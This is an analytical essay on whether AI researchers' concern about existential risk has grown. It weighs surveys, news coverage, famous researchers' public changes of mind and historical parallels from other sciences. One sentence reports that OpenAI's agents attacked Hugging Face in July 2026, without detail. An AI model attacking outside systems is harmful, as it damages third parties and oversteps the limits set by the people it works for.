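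Researchers also disagree about whether to expect human-level AI. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with human-level abilities in all areas, was inevitable. About 5% of this group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. The same paper summarises a separate survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. People who hold that view have less reason to worry about AGI, however likely they think catastrophe would be if it arrived.

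ESPAI probably reaches too few staff at the leading AI companies, who are harder to survey. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at such companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth in AI's abilities. The first result is weak evidence of opinion across the field, because the team looked for people who had published on self-improving AI, approached others at workshops on related subjects and asked interviewees to recommend colleagues. The difference between academics and company researchers is more informative, since the selection favoured interest in the subject in both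 groups. It suggests that a survey with more company researchers might find more concern about rapid self-improvement, though Field's respondents from industry, of whom there were only about 14, were if anything the readiest to call catastrophic risks overstated.

### Why the results do not form a trend

Anybody who wanted to show that researchers had become steadily more alarmed could put the published figures in order of date.

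| Fieldwork | Respondents | Figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 373 conference authors | 2% | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI |
| October 2023 | 2,704 ESPAI respondents | 5% | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI |
| June and July 2024 | 3,718 authors of preprints | 3% | Share naming existential risk as their main worry |
| December 2024 | 1,489 ESPAI respondents | 10% | Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment |
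| February 2026 | 59 specialists in existential risk | 25% | Median probability of extinction or disempowerment before 2100 |
| October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | 20% | Share choosing misaligned AI as the biggest risk |

The numbers in the third column rise from 2% to 25%, apart from one dip and a small fall at the end. But some are probabilities and others are shares of people, and the respondents range from thousands of ordinary authors to a few dozen people who work on AI risk. These differences in questions and samples could have produced the same series even if no researcher had changed their mind since 2019.

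Even the two surveys that asked about a main concern can't be compared, because respondents in 2024 wrote their own answers, which the team sorted into 51 categories, while those in 2026 chose from a short list. A list reminds people of worries that would not have come to mind, and with only a few choices each one gets a larger share. The rise from 3% (or 7% if alignment and control are included) to 20% might reflect the alarming events of 2026, the change of format, or which 103 people happened to reply. The small sample gives the 20% a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and that doesn't account for how Cybernews recruited the respondents.

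Researchers could use a single survey to ask respondents whether they had become more worried since 2022, but people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Repeating a survey with the same question and recruitment method would be more informative, and the open-ended question from 2024 is a good candidate. With another 3,700 or so answers, a change of one percentage point in the share naming existential risk would stand out from chance.

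## Whether attention moved more than opinion

Public discussion of AI risk can grow a great deal while researchers' beliefs stay the same. For example, if a researcher who has put the chance of catastrophe at 10% since 2019 resigns over it, newspapers may report her view as though it were new. This pattern would fit the survey medians, which stayed level from 2022 to 2023. Judging whether it happened, and whether the famous converts had much to do with it, requires knowing how much attention grew and when.

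*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) starts from a theory that would predict more change in attention than in opinion. McCombs and Shaw, two scholars of journalism, argued that news media strongly influence which subjects people think about but have less influence on what they conclude. Their argument concerned ordinary citizens, though, and AI researchers have many sources of information besides the news.

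### News coverage around the spring of 2023

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, used Google to search 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. They kept 5,846 articles that mentioned AI and appeared between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023. In the six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT the monthly average was 132 articles, and in the six months afterwards it was 842, or 6.4 times as many. (Their abstract calls the rise tenfold.)

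Much of that coverage was about new products, so they also measured how often it dealt with danger. A program labelled the situations described in each sentence, such as somebody giving a warning or something being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of this rise occurred because the average article mentioned AI more often (11.8 times, up from 8.8), which gave the program more chances to apply a label. But danger-related labels also grew from 1.76% to 2.19% of all labels, which longer discussions of AI don't explain.

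Two people then read 200 danger-related sentences from each half of the year. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses, such as fraud. References to broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, to around 30%, and some of their writers may have meant extinction.

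The conversions can't explain most of this growth. The number of articles began rising around ChatGPT's release, five months before Hinton left Google, and tracked Google searches for "AI" and "ChatGPT". The period Ryazanov and colleagues studied ended only a month after his resignation and a day after the extinction statement. They also warn that Google may favour recent pages. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in their sample came from the first six months, so the search may have missed older ones and exaggerated the growth.

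A blog post from the University of Nottingham is more directly about extinction. Its author searched the Nexis news archive for English-language articles about AI and existential risk and found over 2,000 since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. Interest picked up from around 2017, six years before the researchers changed their minds. But the total covers 18 years, so it doesn't show how steeply coverage rose in 2023.

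Broader collections of news about AI risks can't fill that gap. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) draws on 12,385 articles from 105 news sites in six countries, but its search terms include "facial recognition", "deepfake" and "driverless car", so an article about a traffic accident could easily be in the collection. Roe and Perkins, in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, analysed 671 British headlines and found that they alternated between promise and danger, but the headlines all date from January to May 2023, so the study has no earlier period for comparison.

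The Swedish study by Bruinsma and colleagues covers the whole period in which the famous researchers changed their minds. They searched newspaper opinion pages from January 2000 to 25 October 2023, one day after AI Impacts finished its third survey, and found 74 pieces that were really about AI. Three readers sorted the pieces by whether their main argument concerned a concrete present risk, a hypothetical or existential one, or no risk. From 2022 onwards, the emphasis shifted towards the concrete risks. As far as 74 articles can show, extinction did not dominate the Swedish debate even in the months when Hinton and Bengio were making headlines. Academics wrote 31 of the pieces and politicians only 14, and Bruinsma and colleagues describe the Swedish parliament as relatively silent on AI.

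Counts of parliamentary speeches would need to be weekly to separate the effect of Hinton's resignation on 1 May from that of the extinction statement on 30 May. Even then, some of the speeches might be late reactions to GPT-4 or the pause letter. Counts of research papers change too slowly to help. Researchers who presented a safety paper at a conference in December 2023 had usually finished it by the spring or early summer, so a rise in such papers that year would mostly reflect decisions made before Hinton resigned.

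An experiment can avoid the problem of timing. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, questioned 350 American adults before and after showing them media items about AI. According to its report, *AI x-risk in the news*, it compared their views on human extinction and asked whether they would vote for a moratorium on AI. No new chatbot came out between the two sets of questions, so any consistent change should be due to the media item. The study took place before Hinton resigned, but the same design could test how his interviews affected readers. Field's experiment on AI researchers was similar, and the texts he showed them barely changed their opinions.

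Public opinion would be a poor substitute for the opinion of the field. Portfolio reports that in the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

### Comparing the sizes of the changes

The news figures in the table compare the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after, and the survey figures compare the summer of 2022 with October 2023.

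| Measure | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI articles a month on 18 news sites | 132 | 842 | 6.4 |
| Share of those articles with danger-related language | 37.7% | 44.8% | 1.2 |
| Researchers' median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Share of researchers who put that probability at 10% or more | 48% | 38% | 0.8 |

Attention clearly rose, while researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe did not. But this doesn't mean attention moved six times as much as opinion, because the number of articles can grow without limit, while a share that starts at 48% can only slightly more than double. The median estimate also tends to stay put and then jump, because respondents favor round numbers.

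Comparing the two shares is fairer and shows a much smaller contrast. Danger-related language spread to another 7% of articles, while the share of researchers giving catastrophe at least a 10% chance fell by ten points, or by less if unworried people were more likely to quit the 2022 survey. The two shares still measure different things, because each article has to be newly written, while a researcher can hold a belief for years without mentioning it.

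News coverage also gives famous people far more weight than a survey does. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study by Brennen and others, which found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in 30 years of US and British coverage. In ESPAI, Hinton would have counted as one respondent among 2,778. A few famous researchers changing their minds could therefore greatly change the coverage without visibly affecting the survey.

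The timing suggests that ChatGPT is much more likely than the researchers' changes of mind to have started the rise in attention. Hinton and Bengio may still have turned some of that attention towards extinction. Measuring this would require comparing weekly counts of articles about extinction with those of articles about AI in general through the spring of 2023.

### Saying in public what one already believed

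The famous researchers' changes of mind could also have mattered without changing anyone's estimate of the risk, by making it easier for worried researchers to speak openly. Someone who feared ridicule in 2022 could point in 2023 to two Turing Award winners who shared their concern.

Suppose that 45 of 100 researchers privately put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, but only five say so publicly. Then a famous colleague speaks out, and soon fifteen are saying so publicly. People following the news would think the number of worried researchers had tripled. A confidential survey would find 45 both before and after, because even before the colleague spoke, respondents could answer honestly with little risk.

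The ESPAI results up to October 2023 fit this account. Many researchers were already worried in the summer of 2022 and could have said so, and the share who were worried did not rise over the following year. But the results would look the same if no additional researchers had spoken up and journalists had just quoted the same few more often. Telling the two explanations apart would require a monthly count of the different researchers who voiced such fears and some record of what they had thought before.

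The small rise in the survey by December 2024 is harder to explain by greater openness, which alone should not change confidential answers. But if worried researchers no longer found an AI risk survey slightly embarrassing, more of them might have taken part, which could have produced the rise.

Hofstadter's interview was probably more a disclosure than a change of mind, if he had been voicing his fears privately since 2014. Bengio describes a real change of belief. Hinton's announcement was both a disclosure and a change of mind, because he had revised his forecasts and also left his employer to speak freely.

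Public speech isn't always more cautious than private belief, and a rise in signatures can overstate how many researchers share a particular fear. Techdirt's *2023*, an opinion piece critical of that year's "AI panic", claims that many signatories of the pause letter did not believe in an existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers. The extinction statement was more specific about the danger, but according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), its organisers kept it to 22 words partly because the signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat might look like.

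There is some direct evidence that researchers hold back from stating their views publicly. An alignment researcher at a major AI company put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25% in AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, but would speak only anonymously. Victoria Krakovna, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, did give her estimate of around 10% over the next 15 years under her own name, in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*. Two interviews are too few to establish which attitude is more common.

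### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years helping to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His post on X drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with him. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

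Hubinger was almost certainly disclosing a view he had held for some time. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a November 2025 post that he adapted from an internal Anthropic document, he recalls a presentation he gave in early 2024 about three ways in which training might produce dangerous AI systems. He had put the chances that each would be catastrophic at 5–10%, 10–15% and 20–25%. Together, these imply a 20% to 50% chance that at least one would be catastrophic, depending on how much the three overlapped. They were not estimates of extinction within ten years, so they can't show whether his figure for that had changed. But someone who held them in 2024 could have written "more than 10%" in 2026 without having become more worried. He revised only one of the three in the post, lowering it to 1–5%.

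Coxon's case is harder to classify. He had evidently become unwilling to keep working at Anthropic, but the reason could be a higher estimate of the danger, a lower opinion of the companies, or both. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he told interviewers that he had at first decided only to leave, so his decision to speak out came later.

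He also wrote that his colleagues already shared the fear, and that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. If both are right, people at these companies had been saying less in public than they believed. But this is the testimony of only two insiders, one of whom was publicly attacking his former employers, and ESPAI includes too few people at such companies to check it.

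Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, may really have changed his view. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He seems to have changed his mind about when the danger might come rather than whether it is real, much as Hinton's change in 2023 was clearest on timing.

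The figures were not new. Axios pointed out that Hinton had given 10% to 20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, in the Los Angeles Times, traces the debate to online forums of the 1990s and notes that it was now reaching many non-experts. In July, two months before Coxon resigned, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling for international work on ways to slow the development of automated AI research, according to CBS News.

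As in 2023, the famous statements came soon after a striking event involving AI systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of AI companies urging a pause. Coxon's post drew an enormous audience, but politicians were reacting before he wrote it.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, then released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. The interviewers recruited people through their own contacts and acknowledged that members of safety teams were over-represented, according to the Czech site SMARTmania. SMARTmania reported the newly published ESPAI results alongside the interviews, as evidence from a broader sample.

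Portfolio used the same results to argue that the fear was not new and that it extended well beyond a few outspoken insiders. The survey supports both points, but its answers date from December 2024, so it can't show whether researchers became more worried in 2026.

Those figures also made researchers' views look closer to Hubinger's than they probably were. His estimate covered only the death of all humans within ten years, while they had answered a broader question with a much longer time limit or none. Because their combined forecast did not reach a 50% chance of HLMI until 2042, many who answered 10% would presumably have given a much lower figure for the next decade.

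## What a famous researcher's change of mind can say about a field

In September 2026, newspapers used a survey to show that a few alarmed insiders were not alone. More often, nobody has surveyed the field lately, and people have to infer its opinion from one famous person's. They are treating that person as a bellwether, someone whose views supposedly show what a wider group thinks or will soon think.

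A famous researcher's view can track the field's opinion by being close to its average, by changing in the same direction at the same time, or by changing first. One of these can be true without the others. For example, if a professor's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is always ten percentage points above her colleagues' average, it overstates the average but changes exactly as the average does.

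### Picking a bellwether after the event

American political reporters have long looked for bellwether counties, which always vote for the winning presidential candidate. Edward Tufte and Richard Sun tested the idea in 1975 and concluded that no bellwether districts exist, "at least not if they are chosen before the fact". Tufte recalls in *Data mining coincidences* that reporters were still emailing about places with unbroken records thirty years later.

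If 3,000 counties chose presidents by coin toss, about three would match the winner ten times in a row, and each would still have an even chance of being wrong the next time. *Reconsidering Bellwether Locations in U.S. Presidential Elections*, by Gimpel, Reeves and Trende, tested several definitions of a bellwether on county results going back to the 1930s. Some definitions did slightly better than others, but bellwethers remained poor predictors of future elections.

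People began to treat Hinton and Bengio as signs of expert opinion on AI risk after the two had changed their minds. Someone choosing a representative of the field in early 2022 could as easily have picked LeCun, who shared their Turing Award and did not become more worried.

### Do famous researchers hold typical views?

The estimated chance of an AI catastrophe depends on which famous person one picks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, lists estimates from eleven well-known people, ranging from under 0.01% (LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Even among the three Turing Award winners, the highest estimate is at least a thousand times the lowest.

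The median on the list is 20%, four times the researchers' median of 5% in October 2023. The list includes people who are not AI researchers, such as Elon Musk, and its figures refer to different kinds of disaster with different deadlines. Even without these problems, it would be a poor sample of expert opinion, since people who publish a probability of doom tend to think about doom a lot.

Hinton and Bengio are not extreme by the field's standards. In December 2024 about a quarter of ESPAI respondents gave 25% or more, so an answer of 20%, Bengio's figure, would have fallen below the most worried quarter.

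Researchers surveyed in 2022 expected to wait about 37 years for HLMI, close to the middle of Hinton's old range of 20 to 50 years. His new range, 5 to 20 years, was entirely below the 24 years that the field expected in October 2023. So Hinton's forecast was typical until he changed it, and his announcement made news partly because his new forecast was unusual. Famous executives are also a poor guide to what experts forecast. Portfolio reports that the median expert on LEAP expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

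### Did the field move with them, or after them?

Researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe did not rise until the December 2024 survey. This is evidence against famous researchers and the field changing their minds about catastrophe at the same time, and is compatible with famous researchers changing their minds first.

Forecasts did move in the same direction during the same period. Researchers expected HLMI sooner and, according to AI Impacts, brought forward by a quarter of a century the date at which machines could fully replace AI researchers, presumably the job on the list they know best.

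The surveys can't show whether Hinton or the field changed forecasts first, because both changes happened between the same two rounds. The next round gives slight evidence that Hinton was ahead of the field. In May 2023 he gave a range of 2028 to 2043. The field's date for HLMI was 2047 that October, outside his range, and 2042 by December 2024, just inside it. But the field's date for the full automation of labour, the other definition of human-level AI, was still 2098, more than half a century after his range ended.

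In an older poll, Müller and Bostrom set out to learn what "the best experts" thought. They published a short version of the results in 2014 and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* in 2016. The median respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, so a group of experts had given dates like those of 2023 about a decade earlier. The poll defined its terms differently and surveyed different people from ESPAI, so it doesn't show that the field later changed its mind and changed it back.

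On some related questions, the field shifted before its famous members did. Support for more safety research had grown by 2022 at the latest. Opinion on the intelligence explosion may also have shifted early. In 2016, half of survey respondents gave the argument for it no more than a 40% chance of being broadly correct, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In 2022, the median respondent put the chance at about even. The Hinton talk that helped persuade Bengio on this point came in May 2023.

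### Two conversions among fifty researchers

If there had been no surveys, how much should two famous researchers' changes of mind have affected anyone's estimate of whether expert opinion had shifted? The percentages that follow are invented and only illustrate the reasoning.

Take 50 eminent researchers who change their minds independently of one another. If opinion among them is stable overall, 5% become more worried over a year and 5% become less worried. If there is a real shift, 15% become more worried. When each person has a chance *p* of becoming more worried, the chance of at least two such conversions is

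1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ − 50*p*(1 − *p*)⁴⁹.

The two subtracted terms are the chances of no conversions and of exactly one. The result is about 72% if *p* is 5% and 99.7% if it is 15%. At least two conversions are therefore only about 1.4 times as likely with a real shift as without one. Seeing them would raise a 50% probability of a real shift to 58%.

The evidence is stronger if people would also have heard about researchers who became less worried, and heard of none. Suppose a real shift reduces the share who become less worried from 5% to 2%. The chance of seeing at least two upward changes and no downward ones is then

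(1 − *d*)⁵⁰ − (1 − *u* − *d*)⁵⁰ − 50*u*(1 − *u* − *d*)⁴⁹,

where *u* and *d* are each person's chances of becoming more and less worried.

| Are downward changes reported? | Stable opinion (5% up, 5% down) | Real shift (15% up, 2% down) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 72% | 99.7% | 1.4 to 1 |
| Yes, and nobody hears of any | 5.7% | 36% | about 6 to 1 |

If a shift in the field's opinion seemed as likely as not beforehand, a likelihood ratio of 6 to 1 would raise its probability to about 86%. Most of that ratio comes from the fact that nobody became less worried, rather than from the two people who became more worried. Among 50 people, the chance that nobody becomes less worried is under 8% if the field's opinion is stable and 36% if it has shifted.

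The public probably would not hear about downward changes. A researcher who becomes less worried has no reason to resign over it. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic lowered one of his estimates in November 2025, he did so in a post whose title, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, gave no sign of the change. On LEAP, 11% of participants lowered their forecasts of AI's importance by more than one level within about a year. If eminent researchers became less worried about catastrophe at that rate, the chance that none of the 50 would do so is about 0.3%. A year without any such reports would then be stronger evidence that downward changes go unreported than that none occurred.

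The calculation also allows for conversions beyond the two known ones. At a 15% rate, seven or eight of the 50 should become more worried. If only two had done so, that would be strong evidence for the 5% rate, since exactly two conversions have a 26% chance at that rate and a 1.1% chance at the 15% rate. Two famous announcements therefore support a large shift only if several other eminent researchers changed their minds quietly.

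Someone who sees famous researchers as bellwethers could reply that the relevant group is three people rather than 50. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had been a recognised trio since they won their award, years before anyone converted, and two of them became more worried. At the same invented rates, the chance of at least two conversions among three people is 0.7% if opinion is stable and 6.1% if it has shifted, a ratio of about 8 to 1. I find this a better argument than counting two conversions among 50, because the group already existed. But there were many other small groups of eminent researchers, and people noticed this one partly because two of its members converted.

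### Shared evidence and mutual influence

The two conversions were not independent, either, since Bengio drew on Hinton's talk. In the extreme case, where one conversion always brings another, two are no more informative than one. The chance of at least one conversion among 50 people is 92% if opinion is stable and nearly 100% if it has shifted, a ratio of less than 1.1 to 1. For the trio, the ratio is 2.7 instead of about 8. The real dependence was weaker, since Bengio's worry had been growing for months before the talk.

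Hinton and Bengio had also seen the same new systems. Few people become less worried in a year of striking advances, even if only a few become more worried. If the share who become less worried is 2% whether or not there is a real shift, the ratio of 6 to 1 drops back to about 1.4 to 1.

If chatbots changed a famous researcher's mind, people can have good reason to expect that the whole field has moved, because most AI researchers tried the chatbots too. But anyone who knows that ChatGPT came out could expect this without hearing of Hinton's resignation. The researchers' changes of mind add something only if they show how experts reacted to the new systems, and two people chosen because they reacted strongly are a poor sample of experts.

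Even if we were certain that opinion had shifted among 50 eminent researchers, the other 20,000 or so people who publish at the leading venues might not have changed their minds. There is some historical evidence on whether the rest of a field usually follows its eminent researchers.

### Eminent scientists in other fields

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die" and a generation familiar with it grows up. Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT, told the radio station CAI that this was a cynical quip, and the station attributes it to Planck's frustration with eminent colleagues. If Planck was right, the leaders of a field should be among the last to change their minds.

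In 1978, Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested the idea by studying British scientists' acceptance of evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The few who still rejected the theory after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. But among the great majority who had accepted it by then, age was unrelated to how quickly they did so. Hektoen International summarises the study as showing that age had no influence, which overlooks the holdouts.

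The study is about age rather than eminence, though older scientists are more often eminent. It also relied on scientists' written opinions. People whose views on Darwin survive in writing were probably better known than the average naturalist of the 1860s, so the study may be better evidence of how opinion spread among prominent scientists than of whether the others followed them.

In geology, older scientists were the first to accept that continents move. Peter Messeri (1988) used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to determine when each began working on that assumption. Those who had done so by 1963, when most of the profession still rejected the idea, were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. After 1966, when discoveries about the sea floor and the earth's magnetic field persuaded many geologists, the gap narrowed and then reversed.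 Messeri argued that a controversial theory is professionally risky, so its first supporters tend to be people with established careers. Once the theory is respectable, younger scientists take it up faster.

This fits Hinton rather well, since he was 75 and had a secure reputation when he left Google. But Messeri dated conversions by what scientists published, so a young geologist who privately believed in moving continents in 1963 and kept quiet would look like a late convert. The older geologists may have been earlier only in stating their belief publicly. Similarly, famous AI researchers may have made it easier for colleagues to voice a fear they already had.

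Opinion leaders, people whose judgement their colleagues tend to follow, seem to have mattered in some cases. A study of the chemical revolution found that the first chemists to accept Lavoisier's theory of oxygen, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to him. Planck's early work on thermodynamics won acceptance partly through Ludwig Boltzmann, who was 14 years older. In both cases, though, the evidence for the new theory was improving at the same time.

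Azoulay and his colleagues found that after star life scientists died, their collaborators soon published less, while outsiders became more active and newcomers entered the field. A living star may therefore affect who works on a subject and what they publish. Agreement between a star and a field's published work would then partly result from the star's influence, making it a poor test of whether the star reflects independent opinion. Confidential surveys such as ESPAI are less exposed to this problem because researchers can answer them without a senior colleague's approval.

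*Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* cites a review by Jones and others that called the overall evidence for Planck's principle "generally mixed". The paper also suggests job security as a reason older geologists changed their minds early. Leaders may sometimes be unimportant, because a new finding can change the minds of senior and junior scientists together. An essay in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) argues that established physicists began to take quantum theory seriously because a surprising experimental result had made it necessary.

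Most of these histories are biased towards theories that won. A senior scientist who adopts a new theory early looks like a leader if the field later accepts it, but like an eccentric in old age if it never does, and historians have less reason to count the second case. These histories therefore can't show how often an eminent scientist's change of mind precedes the field's, which anyone using Hinton as a bellwether needs to know.

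### The case for a lead

There are still good reasons to think Hinton and Bengio might have been ahead of their field. Famous researchers may see new evidence earlier. Hinton worked at Google, and Bengio studied the gap in reasoning that GPT-4 narrowed. Both were also secure enough to hold an unpopular opinion.

The field moved its forecasts earlier first and raised its estimates of catastrophe a round later. This order also fits the idea that the field was repeating, more slowly, the reasoning of the researchers who changed their minds.

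But newcomers to the field or a change in who answered could equally explain the later rise. Another year of new AI systems could too, since it would have given researchers reason to worry more even if Hinton had stayed at Google and said nothing. And the rise was so small that, if the field was following Hinton and Bengio, few researchers had come to share their views by then.

The claim that famous researchers change their minds before their field does is also hard to disprove if it doesn't specify how long before. If a field's worry were as likely to rise as to fall between surveys, it would rise at least once in the next two rounds 75% of the time. Someone who in May 2023 took the conversions as a sign of where the field was heading, and predicted the October results accordingly, would have been right about forecasts but wrong about catastrophe. Counting the prediction about catastrophe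 as correct if the following round bears it out makes the test much easier to pass.

A famous researcher could lead a field by persuading others or by noticing the evidence sooner, and better data would help tell these apart. If Hinton and Bengio persuaded people, worry should have grown most among researchers who had read their arguments or worked closely with them, as with the chemists around Lavoisier. If they only noticed the evidence sooner, worry should have grown just as much among researchers who had used the new systems and paid no attention to either man. AI Impacts could ask respondents whether they had read or worked with the two men, and whether they had used the new systems. The little experimental evidence there is, from Field's study, counts weakly against persuasion.

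To avoid picking bellwethers in hindsight for future changes of mind, somebody could choose 50 eminent researchers now, ask them for the same estimates every year, and publish the downward changes along with the upward ones. After several rounds, comparing their average estimates with the ESPAI results would show whether the eminent researchers tended to shift first.

### What a conversion says about the danger

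Hinton could be a bad guide to what his colleagues think and still be right about AI. In the 1920s almost all geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that continents drift. Continents do move, so geologists' rejection of the theory was poor evidence about the earth. But his critics had good reasons for rejecting his explanation of how they move, and later geologists replaced it with a different one. A poll of geologists in 1925 would not have settled whether continents move or how.

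A change of mind is in one way better evidence about the danger than a long-held opinion, because it suggests that something persuaded the person. Hinton had spent decades developing neural networks, so an old dislike of the technology can't explain his alarm. How much weight his alarm deserves depends on what changed his mind. His argument that copies of a model can share what each of them learns would be just as strong or weak if a student had made it. A reader who has already considered that argument learns from Hinton's change of mind only that a very knowledgeable person finds it convincing.

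Knowing how neural networks work may not make someone good at predicting their effect on humanity. In Jimmys Post's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University objects that many AI experts "don't have a good track record" of forecasting the technology. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and her colleagues accept that AI researchers are not forecasting experts, but point out that their answers to the 2016 survey predicted particular achievements fairly well. That is some reason to trust researchers on what machines will soon do, but nobody can check their record on extinction in the same way.

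Hinton claims little confidence in his own figure. When the BBC asked him in September 2026 about a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, he said it seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

Conversions also count for less as evidence when they are not independent. Suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and thinks an expert like Hinton would be twice as likely to become alarmed if the danger were real as if it were not. His conversion should raise the reader's estimate to about 18%, and a second, independent conversion of the same kind would raise it to about 31%. If the second expert had looked at the same chatbot and listened to the first expert's talk, the estimate should fall between 18% and 31%.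 The first conversion should also raise the estimate by less if the reader had already used that chatbot and allowed for it in the original 10%.
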